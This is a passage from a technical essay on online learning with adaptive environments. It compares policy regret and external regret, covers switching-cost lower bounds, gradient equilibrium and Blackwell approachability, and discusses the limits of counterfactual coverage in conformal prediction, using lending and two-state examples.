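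The two-state example has the same problem. With the original losses, the alternating system would produce the same record in a second world, where good and bad rounds alternate by the calendar, whatever anyone does. Its states, actions and losses are exactly the same in both worlds, and so are the replayed losses. But the induced loss of constant caution is 0.10 in the calendar world and zero in the original one. The engineer can't determine from this record, however long it is, which figure is right.

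This reply shows that judging between rules takes more than a record of outcomes. It doesn't show that the judgment is impossible, nor does Dawid claim so. He proposes assuming that some relationship stays the same across different conditions, then testing that assumption. For the aspirin, the conditions might be that a doctor makes patients take it, a doctor makes them go without, or patients decide for themselves. If headaches last equally long after an aspirin whoever made the decision, and likewise without one, then data from patients who chose for themselves can predict what happens when the doctor decides. Researchers can test this assumption by comparing the groups.

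In the two-state world, the engineer could toss a coin to choose the action in some rounds. If bad rounds keep following bold actions chosen this way, a calendar fixed in advance is no longer a plausible explanation. The engineer can then work out the induced losses of 0.50 and 0.00, assuming the pattern continues when one rule is used in every round.

That last assumption is harder to defend in the lender's case. The lender could use a stricter threshold in randomly chosen months and compare the defaults with those in other months. But applicants may behave differently under a permanent policy than during a one-month trial, for example because they need more than a month to learn what improves their scores.

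Arora and colleagues make this kind of assumption precise by supposing that the loss in any round depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. Once a system has repeated one action for m rounds, its losses for as long as it continues are the same as if it had taken that action from the start. In the two-state world m is 1, so a single round of caution removes the effects of earlier boldness. For a lender whose loans make some borrowers richer and leave others in debt, m could be larger than the number of decisions in its records.

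## Regret and policy regret against an adversary that adapts

Online learning theory usually judges a method by its regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed alternative. Measuring the alternative by replayed loss gives external regret, and measuring it by induced loss gives policy regret. Let L(t; …) again be the loss in round t given every action so far. Then, summing over rounds 1 to T,

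external regret = Σ L(t; a(1), …, a(t−1), a(t)) − min over b of Σ L(t; a(1), …, a(t−1), b)

policy regret = Σ L(t; a(1), …, a(t−1), a(t)) − min over b of Σ L(t; b, …, b, b)

The system that alternated between bold and cautious actions lost 0.15T in total. Constant caution, the best fixed alternative, had a replayed loss of 0.10T and an induced loss of zero. The system's external regret was therefore 0.05T and its policy regret 0.15T, or 50 and 150 after 1,000 rounds. Theorists say a method learns if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that regret per round shrinks to zero. The alternating system fails this test for both kinds of regret.

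A method can also achieve low external regret by making its alternatives worse. Arora and colleagues describe an environment that responds to one action by giving every action a loss of 1 in the next round. A player who keeps repeating that action loses 1 in almost every round, but so does every alternative when scored on the same recorded losses, so external regret stops growing. They write that such a player is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

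Arora and colleagues found only two earlier works on the problem of an adversary that adapts. In 2002, Merhav and colleagues gave a method with policy regret of order T^(2/3) under full information, where the player sees the loss of every action after each round. They did not discuss what was wrong with ordinary regret. In 2006, de Farias and Megiddo studied bandit feedback, where the player sees only the loss of the action it took. They dropped regret and assumed that a player can learn the true value of any action, at any time, by repeating it long enough. Arora and colleagues asked when a player can keep policy regret low without that assumption.

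### An adversary that remembers the first move

Their first answer was negative. For any method, there is an adaptive adversary that makes policy regret grow in proportion to T.

Suppose there are two actions, A and B. The adversary knows the player's method, so it can work out which action the player is more likely to choose first, say A. Both actions have a loss of 0 in round 1. From round 2 on, both have a loss of 1 if the player chose A first and 0 if the player chose B first.

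The player opens with A at least half the time, so its expected loss over 1,000 rounds is at least 499.5. A player who always chose B would lose nothing, so the expected policy regret is also at least 499.5. External regret is zero because the two actions have the same loss in every round. Choosing the opening at random doesn't eliminate policy regret, because with k actions some opening has a probability of at least 1/k, and the adversary can punish that one.

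The player can't learn from this mistake because it makes the first move only once. Like the robot stuck in mud, it has no safe option after the wrong first move, so a long-run loss bound fails here too.

Arora and colleagues construct a different adversary against EXP3, a standard method for bandit feedback that gradually shifts probability towards actions with lower losses. The adversary runs a copy of EXP3 and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that the copy gives it. With two actions, EXP3 drifts towards choosing each half the time and loses about 0.5 per round. But if a player always chose A, the copy would be updated with A's losses and shift probability to B, so A's loss would fall towards zero. EXP3's policy regret therefore grows in proportion to T, although the usual guarantee on its external regret still holds.

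### Holding each action for a block

Both adversaries need a long memory. Against an adversary that remembers only the m previous actions, Arora and colleagues showed how to turn an ordinary method with low external regret into one with low policy regret.

The player divides the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. At the start of each block, the ordinary method picks an action, and the player repeats it until the block ends. The method then receives the block's average loss as if it were the loss of a single round.

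Suppose the method's external regret over J rounds is at most C√J for some constant C. It runs on T/τ blocks, so its regret in block-average losses is at most C√(T/τ). Each block has τ rounds, so multiplying by τ bounds the regret over all T rounds by C√(Tτ).

That figure compares the player with an alternative action held through each block, starting from the history the player actually produced. During the first m rounds of a block, this history can still change the loss, by at most 1 per round. From then on, the environment remembers only the alternative action, so replayed loss and induced loss are equal. The difference between them is therefore at most m per block, or mT/τ in total. A leftover part of a block adds at most τ:

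policy regret ≤ C√(Tτ) + mT/τ + τ

Longer blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. If τ is proportional to T^(1/3), both terms are of order T^(2/3). With C = 1, m = 1 and a million rounds, blocks of 100 rounds give a bound of 10,000 + 10,000 + 100 = 20,100, or about 0.02 per round. The original √T rate would give 1,000, or 0.001 per round.

In the second version of the two-state world, bold actions had a lower immediate loss but led to the bad state, and replay wrongly ranked boldness above caution. Using blocks corrects this ranking. Over a block of 100 rounds, always acting boldly gives an average loss of at least 0.496, while always acting cautiously gives at most 0.154. Most of the damage from bold actions falls within the bold blocks, so the method counts it against boldness.

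This is much harder for a lender whose decisions can each affect losses for the next 1,000 applications. The lender needs blocks of 20,000 applications to bring the second term down to 0.05 per round. With C = 1, it needs eight million applications in total to bring the first term down to 0.05 as well. It would have to keep each threshold for a full block, even if that threshold was clearly causing defaults.

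### Why switching is expensive

Arora and colleagues did not know whether a better method could beat T^(2/3). *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proved that no method can under bandit feedback, apart from logarithmic factors. The adversary in the proof fixes a table of losses in advance and adds 1 to the loss whenever the player changes action, so it needs a memory of only one round.

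In the table, one action is always slightly better than the others, but all their losses drift up and down together at random. A player who sees a low loss can't tell whether the action was good or every action's loss was low that round. To find out, the player has to switch actions and compare the losses before and after. If the drift were independent from round to round, the player could average it out by staying with one action for a while and then with another. If it were an ordinary random walk, the losses would eventually leave the range from 0 to 1. Dekel and colleagues avoided both problems by building a walk that takes steps on many time scales.

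Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013), had already explained where the exponent comes from, in a version that let losses drift outside a fixed range. If one action is better by 0.01 per round, detecting the gap takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 switches, which add 10,000 to the player's loss. Over a million rounds, a player who never finds the better action can lose an extra 0.01 per round, which also adds up to 10,000.

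With full information, players facing switching costs can still achieve regret of order √T, because they can compare actions without switching. But full information doesn't make this rate achievable against every adversary with a memory of one round. Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, delayed each loss by a round, so that the loss in round t depends on the action taken in round t−1, plus any switching cost. The player sees the loss for every current action, but these losses all depend on the previous action actually taken, so they don't show what a different previous action would have led to. The best possible regret rate is again T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

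Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, settled the remaining logarithmic factor for bandit feedback. For a fixed number of actions, the best achievable regret grows as (T/log T)^(2/3), slightly slower than with simple blocks. Gan's method switches at random times within blocks and gives extra weight to losses just before and after a switch, when the shared drift has had little time to change.

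### When the two kinds of regret conflict

A method with low policy regret can still have high external regret, even though policy regret looks like the stricter standard. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) showed that in some environments no method can keep both low.

Their example rewards a player for breaking a habit and then punishes it. Written as losses, repeating an action a third time costs 0.5, and changing after two identical actions costs 0. If the last two actions differed, the next loss is 1 whatever the player does. Always choosing A has an average loss of 0.5, which no other strategy can beat in the long run, so its policy regret is zero. But on replay, B would have cost 0 in every round after the second, so external regret is about 0.5T. (These exact numbers leave a loophole, because playing A, A, B, B and so on has low regret of both kinds.)

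The second version of the two-state world has the same conflict without a loophole. Each bold action saves 0.05 immediately and adds 0.40 to the next loss, for a net cost of 0.35. Apart from effects in the first and last rounds,

external regret = 0.05 × number of cautious rounds

policy regret = 0.35 × number of bold rounds

Every round is either bold or cautious, so at least one of the two must grow in proportion to T. A method that minimizes external regret will be bold in almost every round, and its average loss will be near 0.50 when 0.15 was possible.

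The conflict between low external regret and low policy regret can disappear when the opponent is also learning and pursuing its own interests. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues proved that two players who both use stable methods with low external regret also have low policy regret. A method is stable if changing the opponent's last m moves barely changes what the method does next. EXP3 is stable if m grows more slowly than √T, where T is the number of rounds.

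However, this result uses a version of policy regret that changes only the player's last m moves and keeps the earlier history. This is equivalent to the original definition if the opponent responds only to the last m rounds, but an opponent running EXP3 also responds to earlier ones. Borrowers who adjust slowly over years might be stable in this sense and still behave very differently under a lending policy that had been in force from the start.

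### Conditions on how an opponent may react

Most real systems also have states that change, such as a borrower's credit score. In a Markov game, two players' actions together determine both the reward and the next state. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) studied policy regret in Markov games played over many episodes. In each episode, the learner uses a policy that specifies an action for every state and step, and the opponent responds with its own policy.

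An opponent with limited memory can still be hard to learn against. If it changes how it reacts from one episode to the next, it can force the learner to play a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the length of an episode. Even if it always reacts in the same way, it may respond to nearly identical policies in unrelated ways, so the learner has to try almost every policy. With five states, four steps and two actions, there are 2^20 policies, or about a million.

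Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore require the opponent to be consistent: its response in a given state depends only on what the learner's recent policies do in that state. In the small example, the learner then has to estimate at most 40 responses if the opponent reacts only to the current policy. Under this condition, the learner can achieve policy regret of order √T, even if the opponent remembers several episodes. The T^(2/3) lower bound doesn't apply because its proof requires losses that drift arbitrarily over time, and here the rules of the game and the opponent's way of reacting stay fixed.

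They argue that consistency is natural for self-interested opponents. In lending, consistency would mean that applicants with short credit histories respond only to the lender's rule for short histories. It would fail if they also reacted to how the lender treats relatives with longer histories.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) allows states that the learner can't observe directly and replaces consistency with smoothness, which means that a small change in the learner's policy, as the opponent perceives it, can cause only a small change in the opponent's response. The best rate is again of order √T. The method also handles opponents who never completely forget old policies, as long as the influence of those policies fades geometrically.

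*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) allows losses to depend on all past actions, without requiring the effects of older actions to fade, but limits the total effect over T rounds to order √T. Over a million rounds, this allows a total effect of around 1,000, or an average of 0.001 per round. The two-state world is far outside this limit because one bold action there raises the next loss by 0.40.

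All these conditions concern responses to policies that the learner may never have tried, so a lender can't confirm them from its ledger.

### A target is not a rival

A long-run loss bound compares the system's average loss with a fixed target, not with another rule's loss, so it limits neither regret nor policy regret.

In the second two-state world with a target of 0.20, constant caution is a safe fallback with K = 8, because even after a bold action, eight cautious rounds have an average loss of exactly 0.20. A system that is bold in one round out of seven meets the target exactly, but its policy regret grows as 0.05T and its external regret as about 0.043T.

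Low external regret doesn't guarantee that a system meets the target either. A system that is always bold in this world has no external regret, but its average loss is close to 0.50.

By contrast, a guarantee that policy regret per round shrinks to zero implies the long-run loss bound, provided the bound's premise holds and the comparison includes the fallback. Under that premise, the fallback's long-run induced loss is at most ε, so the system's long-run average loss must also be at most ε. But the bound doesn't imply low policy regret.

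Low policy regret is not always the better goal, because how useful it is to compare a rule with others depends on the loss used. Under the lender's loss, rejecting every applicant has an induced loss of zero, so a lender that minimized policy regret would approve almost nobody. A lender with a target of 0.05 instead deliberately accepts some defaults in order to make loans.

### What the update does guarantee

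These updates do have a property that Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani named gradient equilibrium. Many online methods move a parameter a small step down the slope, or gradient, of the latest loss function. A sequence of parameters is in gradient equilibrium if the average of these gradients tends to zero. In the lender's update, ℓ(t) − ε takes the place of the gradient, so equilibrium means that average loss tends to ε.

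Neither gradient equilibrium nor low external regret implies the other, even when the data can't react. Suppose the loss in every round is the distance of a parameter θ from zero. If θ alternates between 1 and −1, the slopes of the loss are also 1 and −1 and average zero, so the sequence is in equilibrium. But its loss is 1 per round, while a fixed θ of 0 would have no loss. If θ shrinks towards zero from above, its loss and regret per round both approach zero, but the slope is always 1, so the sequence is not in equilibrium.

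They also give an example with squared error, a loss whose slope changes smoothly. Suppose the temperature repeats −1, −1, 2. Its average is 0, and always forecasting 0 gives a mean squared error of 2, the lowest for any fixed forecast. Forecasting −1, −1 and about 4.45 gives the same mean squared error, so the forecaster has no regret. But the average forecast is about 0.82 degrees too high, however long the pattern continues.

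If the loss functions are convex, meaning that their slopes never decrease as the parameter grows, equilibrium does guarantee that adding the same amount to every past decision could not have lowered the average loss in the long run. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this "no move regret". In the example of 1 and −1, shifting both values by 0.5 gives 1.5 and −0.5, whose average distance from zero is still 1. This comparison is also a replay, because it assumes that the shifted decisions would have faced the same loss functions.

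For prediction sets, the relevant function is the quantile loss, which penalizes a threshold more for being too low than for being too high when the coverage target is above 50 percent. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025) showed in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* that low external regret on this loss implies correct coverage if outcomes are independent draws from one distribution and the threshold does not depend on the features of individual cases. Low regret does not imply correct coverage on arbitrary sequences. For example, if every error score is 0.5 and the thresholds are 0.4, 0.49, 0.499 and so on, regret per round shrinks to zero while every set misses the true outcome.

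Swap regret, a stronger kind of regret, compares the method with alternatives that replace each threshold value by another, for example using 0.6 whenever the method used 0.5. Ramalingam and colleagues found that, under mild conditions, low swap regret is equivalent to correct coverage within each group of rounds that shared a threshold. This requirement rules out methods that get the right average coverage by mixing sets that are far too wide with sets that are far too narrow. However, swap regret still evaluates the alternatives on the recorded outcomes.

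### Blackwell's game

The mathematics behind these guarantees goes back to a 1956 paper by the statistician David Blackwell. He studied repeated games in which each round gives a player several scores at once. A set of scores is approachable if the player can force the running average into it, or arbitrarily close to it, whatever the opponent does. Blackwell proved that a closed convex set is approachable exactly when, for every direction in which the average might lie outside the set, the player has a move that keeps the next score from lying beyond the set in that direction, whatever the opponent chooses.

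The lender has a single score, the latest loss minus ε, and wants its average at or below zero. The condition then requires a decision whose loss cannot exceed ε. Rejecting the applicant is such a decision, and it is a safe fallback with K = 1.

Principato and Stoltz score prediction sets separately on misses and width. Their method guarantees the miss rate on any data and produces narrower sets when the opponent's behaviour is more predictable. They cite a proof that no useful guarantee on width is possible in the adversarial setting without further assumptions.

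*Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2026) proves that an algorithm for either problem can be used to solve the other, with the same error rate up to a constant factor. Gradient equilibrium becomes one of Blackwell's games when the negative slopes are the scores and the single point zero is the target. Earlier work had shown that approachability is equivalent in this sense to minimizing external regret and to calibration, so an algorithm for any of the four problems can now be used to solve the others.

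This equivalence is compatible with the examples in which an algorithm achieves equilibrium or low regret, one without the other. To minimize external regret with an algorithm for gradient equilibrium, an engineer has to give it one score for each alternative action, equal to the player's loss minus that action's replayed loss. The goal is for no average score to be positive. An algorithm that keeps the lender's loss near ε uses a different score and doesn't also keep these scores low.

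The same construction doesn't work directly for policy regret, because each score in Blackwell's game depends only on the two players' current moves, while an induced loss depends on what the opponent would have done after a different history. If the opponent has a short memory, the learner can solve this by treating each block of rounds as a single move. The blocks must be long enough that most of the loss in each one comes from the action being tested.

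## What a good past average implies about later rounds

The long-run loss bound concerns the average over rounds that have already happened, which is why Lekeufack and colleagues describe their guarantee as retrospective in flavour. People usually read a good record as a forecast, though. A lender that has kept its average loss at 5 percent for years will tend to expect 5 percent next year and may decide to stop adjusting its threshold, but the bound justifies neither.

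The bound also applies to later rounds if the lender keeps running the update rule, since the proof can start at any round. But a good record loosens the bound. For the lender that starts at λ = 0.10 with a target of 0.05 and a step size of 0.01, the bound allows at most 16 defaults in the first hundred applications. Suppose the first 1,000 applications bring 30 defaults, 20 fewer than the target allows. This raises λ by 0.20, to 0.30. The bound now allows 36 defaults in the next hundred applications, because λ has further to fall before the lender stops lending.

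To say more about later rounds, the lender has to assume something about the world.

### The average risk behind the record

The weakest useful assumption is that outcomes have probabilities, which may depend on the past in any way at all. Let r(t) be the expected loss in round t, given everything that happened before it. This is the conditional risk of the decision rule in use, in the situation the system has reached. With probability at least 1 − δ,

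|realized average loss − average of r(1), …, r(T)| ≤ √(log(2/δ) / (2T))

For 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.014. If 500 of the lender's 10,000 applications ended in default, the average probability of default was between 3.6 and 6.4 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The lender can therefore reject the idea that the average probability was far above the observed 5 percent and luck kept the losses down.

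The result follows from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. The difference D(t) = ℓ(t) − r(t) is the part of each loss that is due to chance. Given the past, D(t) has an average of zero and lies in an interval of length 1, so the conditional expected value of exp(s·D(t)) is at most exp(s²/8) for any s > 0. Multiplying these factors over T rounds shows that the sum of the D(t) exceeds x with probability at most exp(s²T/8 − sx). This bound is smallest at s = 4x/T, where it equals exp(−2x²/T). Doubling it to cover negative sums as well, and setting the result equal to δ, gives the formula.

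The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) has a margin twice as wide because its proof uses only the fact that D(t) lies between −1 and 1. It illustrates this kind of sequence with a gambler who bets on a fair coin. The gambler can choose each stake after seeing all the earlier tosses, but no betting strategy is profitable on average. Similarly, past losses may determine who applies next, how much debt they have and how they respond to the lender. These changes affect r(t), but the difference between the loss and r(t) still averages zero.

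The textbook assumes independent data so that it can apply r(t) to new cases. If every case is drawn independently from one fixed population, r(t) is also the risk that the same rule would have on a fresh case. Without independence, r(t) is the rule's risk only in the situation where the system used it.

The inequality also doesn't limit the risk in the next round. In the lender's case, it places the sum of 10,000 conditional risks between 364 and 636, and one more round can add anything from 0 to 1. The fraud ring shows how much the conditional risk can vary between rounds. Its applicants default whenever they get a loan, so r(t) is 1 when the lender approves one and 0 when it rejects one. The realized average exactly equals the average conditional risk, even though every loan to the ring is certain to default.

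In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) apply the same reasoning to differences between two forecasters' scores. They compared the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, without assuming that the games were independent or that either forecaster's skill was constant. Vegas scored better on average over most of the period. They stress that a better average doesn't mean better forecasts in every game. It also doesn't show which forecaster will do better on tomorrow's game.

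The formula above holds only for a number of rounds fixed in advance. A manager who checks the ledger every day and reports the average when it looks best has more than a 5 percent chance of being wrong. Choe and Ramdas avoid this problem by using confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at all times simultaneously, so the manager can stop on any day.

To make claims about individual rounds, we have to assume a limit on how quickly the world changes. Gibbs and Candès proved that their method misses with approximately the right probability in most rounds if the data shift slowly and the prediction algorithm has a certain simple form. Their analysis also suggests making the step size proportional to the square root of the speed at which the best setting moves, so if that setting moves four times as fast, the steps should be twice as large.

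### Freezing the threshold

An engineer may want to stop updating λ and keep one value, perhaps because a regulator approves only fixed rules. If the data are independent draws from one population, each value of λ has a fixed risk, and the engineer can choose one in several sound ways.

Keeping the latest threshold is unreliable if the step size was constant, because the threshold never stops swinging and the engineer might stop at an extreme. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) proved in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* that the threshold settles on the correct value if the steps shrink at a suitable rate. The steps must add up to infinity, so that the threshold can reach the correct value from any starting point, but their squares must have a finite sum, so that the random movements die out. Steps of 1/t^0.6 in round t meet both conditions.

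Smaller steps weaken the guarantee for adversarial data. Suppose the error scores lie between 0 and 1. After 10,000 rounds, a constant step of 0.1 keeps the miss rate within 0.0011 of its target on any sequence, while a step of 1/t^0.6 in round t guarantees only that it is within 0.05. Convergence is also slow on independent data. Under some conditions on the distribution of scores, the results of Gui and colleagues imply that halving the average error in the per-round miss probability takes about ten times as many rounds.

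The engineer can also pick one of the past values of λ at random and keep it, which works with any step size. On independent data, that value's expected loss on a new case is the average of r(1), …, r(T), which the inequality relates to the realized average. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile, in *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms*, proved this link between past losses and average risk for any online algorithm with bounded losses.

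But the engineer draws only once. If half of the past rules have a risk of 0 and the other half a risk of 0.10, the average risk is 0.05, but the engineer has an even chance of drawing a rule with a risk of 0.10. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also give a way to choose a good rule instead of drawing one at random. They score each past rule on the cases that arrived after the algorithm produced it, and add a penalty that is larger when there were fewer such cases. With high probability, the rule with the lowest total has a risk not much above the realized average.

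That method minimizes risk, which for the lender means rejecting everyone. The lender would rather have the threshold that approves the most applicants while still meeting its risk target. Ordinary calibration on past cases finds such a threshold, but it guarantees only that the risk meets the target on average over all the sets of past cases the lender might have had. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, calculate that with 500 calibration cases and a 10 percent target, the resulting prediction rule has a 48 percent chance of a true miss rate above the target. They add a safety margin that keeps the true risk at or below the target with high probability, however many cases the engineer has collected when the updates stop. The margin shrinks as cases accumulate, and they prove that no margin can shrink faster and still work.

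Hultberg and colleagues assume that cases are independent and that future cases come from the same population or from one that differs in a known way. A lender that freezes its threshold doesn't usually know how the new policy will change its applicants.

### Why a frozen rule can fail after a perfect record

In the original two-state world, bold actions lead to the bad state and cautious ones to the good state. The update rule met its target of 0.15 there by repeating a 16-round cycle of six bold actions and ten cautious ones.

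If the engineer freezes λ above zero at the start of a round when the state is good, the system is bold in every round from then on. Its first loss is 0.1, below the target, and every later loss is 0.5. If the engineer instead freezes λ at or below zero, the system is always cautious and its losses soon stop.

Drawing a value of λ at random from the cycle gives a 6 in 16 chance of constant boldness and a 10 in 16 chance of constant caution. The expected long-run loss is 0.1875, compared with the realized average of 0.15. Smaller steps wouldn't help, because the system reached 0.15 only by switching between boldness and caution, and no fixed value of λ has that average loss in this world.

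The argument for independent data fails here because the risk of a setting depends on the state as well as on λ. Half of the bold rounds in the cycle had a loss of only 0.1 because cautious rounds came just before them, and a frozen bold rule has no cautious rounds. A random draw can still work with some kinds of feedback. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves a similar result for forecasts when each outcome reacts to the current forecast but not to earlier ones.

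### Environments that forget where they started

A record can also support a forecast when decisions do change the state, if the system has used the same policy throughout and will keep using it, and if the environment is ergodic under that policy. The policy may depend on the current state, and it may be randomized. An environment is ergodic under a policy if the long-run share of rounds spent in each state is the same wherever the run begins. The long-run average loss is then the same from every starting point, and a long enough record approximates it.

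For example, suppose a system in the two-state world tosses a fair coin each round to choose between bold and cautious. It spends half its time in each state. Its average loss is 0.05 in the good state and 0.35 in the bad one, so its long-run average is 0.20 whichever state it starts in. Its average over 10,000 rounds will be close to 0.20, and so will its average over the next 10,000.

The update rule can also count as a fixed policy if we treat λ as part of the state. The 16-round cycle repeats for as long as the updates continue, so the policy's future average will match its past average of 0.15. Freezing λ creates a different policy, for which there is no past data.

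Suppose a lender opens a branch in a new town, and chance events in the first month give it a permanent reputation among either careful or reckless borrowers, with equal probability. Under the lender's fixed policy, the average loss is 0.02 with careful borrowers and 0.08 with reckless ones. The two reputations correspond to regions that the branch can't leave once it enters them, so the environment isn't ergodic.

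If the first branch attracts careful borrowers, its average loss after 10,000 applications will be about 0.02. This predicts the branch's own future losses, because the branch will stay in the same region. But it's a poor guide to a second branch with the same policy, which has an even chance of an average loss of 0.08. That figure can't be inferred from the first branch's records, even though the realized average accurately estimates the conditional risks at that branch.

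Ergodicity alone doesn't determine how long a record must be to reflect the long-run average. Suppose a branch's reputation can flip in either direction, with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per application. The environment is now ergodic, and the long-run average is 0.05 for every branch. Yet a branch has about a 90 percent chance of going 10,000 applications without a flip, so most records of that length will still average about 0.02 or 0.08. The length needed depends on the mixing rate, which measures how quickly the influence of an environment's past fades.

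### Environments that allow recovery

Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, ask when an agent can learn to act well although its early mistakes affect everything that follows. They call an environment recoverable if, after any finite series of actions, some policy can still achieve the best long-run average that was available at the beginning. (They measure rewards, but the definition works equally well for losses.)

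The robot stuck in the mud is in an environment that isn't recoverable. Under the lender's loss, every environment is recoverable, because the lender can make its average loss approach zero by rejecting all applicants from now on. We can therefore use recoverability to establish what is still possible, but not to forecast how one policy will perform, as we can with ergodicity.

Recovery can be slow. In a simple version of one of Ryabko and Hutter's examples, an agent on a staircase can move one floor per round. It has no loss in a round if it stays on the ground floor, and a loss of 1 in any round it spends moving or on another floor. After climbing 1,000 floors, it needs 1,000 rounds to get back. The environment is recoverable, since the average loss eventually returns towards zero, but the loss during recovery is as large as the number of mistakes. Recoverability alone therefore doesn't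 guarantee the fixed deadline K that a safe fallback needs.

Ryabko and Hutter call an environment value-stable if the loss from recovering after earlier actions grows more slowly than the number of those actions. For instance, if the loss is √k after k actions, 10,000 bad actions lead to a loss of only 100. They proved that for any list of value-stable environments, even an infinite one, a single policy can achieve the best long-run average in each environment without being told which one it is in. For environments that are merely recoverable, they proved only that the agent's running average will come close to the best value again and again, and it may get much worse in between.

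They also show why speed matters. Suppose a safe action earns 1 in every round. In one world, a second action always earns nothing. In other worlds, it starts to earn 2 once the number of safe rounds has passed a threshold, which differs between worlds, and the agent has used the second action for more rounds in a row than the total number of safe rounds so far. To find out which kind of world it is in, the agent has to keep trying longer and longer runs of the second action. If that action never earns anything, the agent's average reward falls to one half or less at the end of each such run, when it could have been 1. If the agent stops testing, it may miss a reward of 2 per round forever, and its steady record of 1 per round is the same whether or not it is missing that reward.

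When an environment isn't recoverable, Ryabko and Hutter use a weaker target, which is the best average a policy can still achieve from the worst position the agent could get into. They proved that, under a condition similar to value-stability, a single policy can do at least this well in every environment on a list. For the delivery robot, the worst position is the mud, where every policy has an average loss of 1, so any policy meets this target.

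## Coverage for the actions that were not taken

A system's choices also determine which outcomes it records, so the records can be misleading even about current conditions. Suppose the lender now gives every applicant a loan, at either a fixed or a variable interest rate. For each kind of loan, a model predicts how much the applicant will repay in the first year, and the lender puts a margin around the prediction to form a prediction set. The score of an outcome is the size of the prediction error in thousands of dollars, so the set covers the outcome if the score is no larger than the margin. The lender must set the margin for variable-rate loans from past variable-rate loans, because it never learns what its fixed-rate customers would have repaid at a variable rate.

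Half of the applicants have steady incomes, and their scores for variable-rate loans are uniform between 0 and 1. These are the calm cases. The other half have irregular incomes, and their scores are uniform between 0 and 3. These are the volatile cases. The lender prefers to give variable-rate loans to people with steady incomes, so 90 percent of its variable-rate loans are calm cases. A margin q between 0 and 1 covers a share q of the calm cases and q/3 of the volatile ones, which gives

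coverage on the record = 0.9 × q + 0.1 × q/3 = 0.933q

coverage over all applicants = 0.5 × q + 0.5 × q/3 = 0.667q

Coverage on the record is 90 percent when the margin q is about 0.964. The same margin covers only 64 percent of all applicants, and only 32 percent of the volatile cases. More loans don't help, because they have the same mix of calm and volatile cases. The margin has to be 2.4 to cover 90 percent of all applicants. Coverage on the record is then 98 percent, so a lender that looked only at its record would think the sets were too wide.

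The error matters when the lender uses the sets to decide which loan to offer. For someone with an irregular income, the prediction for a variable-rate loan looks far more reliable than it is.

### Three ways to count coverage

Qiao and colleagues distinguish three kinds of coverage:

- Marginal coverage is the share of all rounds in which the set for the chosen action contained the outcome.
- Action-conditional coverage is the same share, counted only over the rounds in which the system chose a particular action.
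- Counterfactual coverage is the share of all rounds in which the set for a particular action contained the outcome that this action had, or would have had.

The lender can calculate marginal and action-conditional coverage from its ledger, but not counterfactual coverage. In the example, variable-rate loans have 90 percent action-conditional coverage and 64 percent counterfactual coverage.

Qiao and colleagues point out that adaptive conformal inference guarantees long-run marginal coverage no matter how the system picks its actions and computes its margins from past scores.

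Qiao and colleagues prove that counterfactual coverage can fail permanently for methods that calibrate each action on its own recorded scores. They describe the size of the failure with a number ρ, the largest difference that switching from one action to another can make, in any context, to the probability of any event, such as a repayment below $5,000. This number is 0 if the choice of action never affects the distribution of outcomes within a context, and it can be as high as 1.

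Their theorem says that for every sufficiently small ρ above zero, there is an environment where the expected error in counterfactual coverage for the worst action is at least

c × ρ − L × (tracking error)

Here c and L are positive constants, and the tracking error measures how far the method is from its target on the recorded scores. As the method matches its record more closely, the tracking error shrinks to zero, but the gap of c × ρ remains.

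The environment in the proof has two contexts and two actions. Each action's outcomes are more spread out in one context than in the other, and the system chooses the action three times as often in the context with the smaller spread. If the larger spread is 25 percent greater than the smaller one, ρ is about 0.11. A margin that covers 90 percent of the recorded rounds then covers about 88 percent of all rounds.

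However, a small ρ doesn't guarantee a small gap. In the lender's example, if fixed-rate and variable-rate loans have the same distribution of repayments within each income group, ρ is zero, but counterfactual coverage is still 26 points too low. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of applicants is enough to cause the gap.

Better scores can sometimes remove the problem. If the lender divides each error by 1 in calm cases and by 3 in volatile ones, the scores are uniform between 0 and 1 in both groups, so the mix of cases no longer matters. In a simulation by Qiao and colleagues, dividing by the true spread reduced the gap for adaptive conformal inference from 0.283 to 0.007. With a spread estimated by a running average, the gap was 0.116.

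### Counting a rare choice more than once

When the spread is unknown, the lender can correct the mix itself if it chooses loans at random with known probabilities. An action's propensity is the probability with which the system chose it in a given round. Suppose the lender gives a variable-rate loan with probability 0.9 in calm cases and 0.1 in volatile ones, which produces the 90 percent mix. Each variable-rate loan in a volatile case then has propensity 0.1, so it stands for ten volatile applicants.

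The method of Qiao and colleagues, propensity-weighted online conformal prediction, keeps a separate control parameter λ for every action. In each round, it does the following for each action:

1. It sets the margin so that a share 1 − λ of the action's recorded scores fall within it. A larger λ gives a narrower set.
2. After the system has drawn its action and seen the outcome, it computes a weighted miss Z. If the system chose this action and the set missed, Z is 1 divided by the propensity. Otherwise Z is 0.
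3. It adds η(ε − Z) to λ, where η is the step size and ε the target miss rate.

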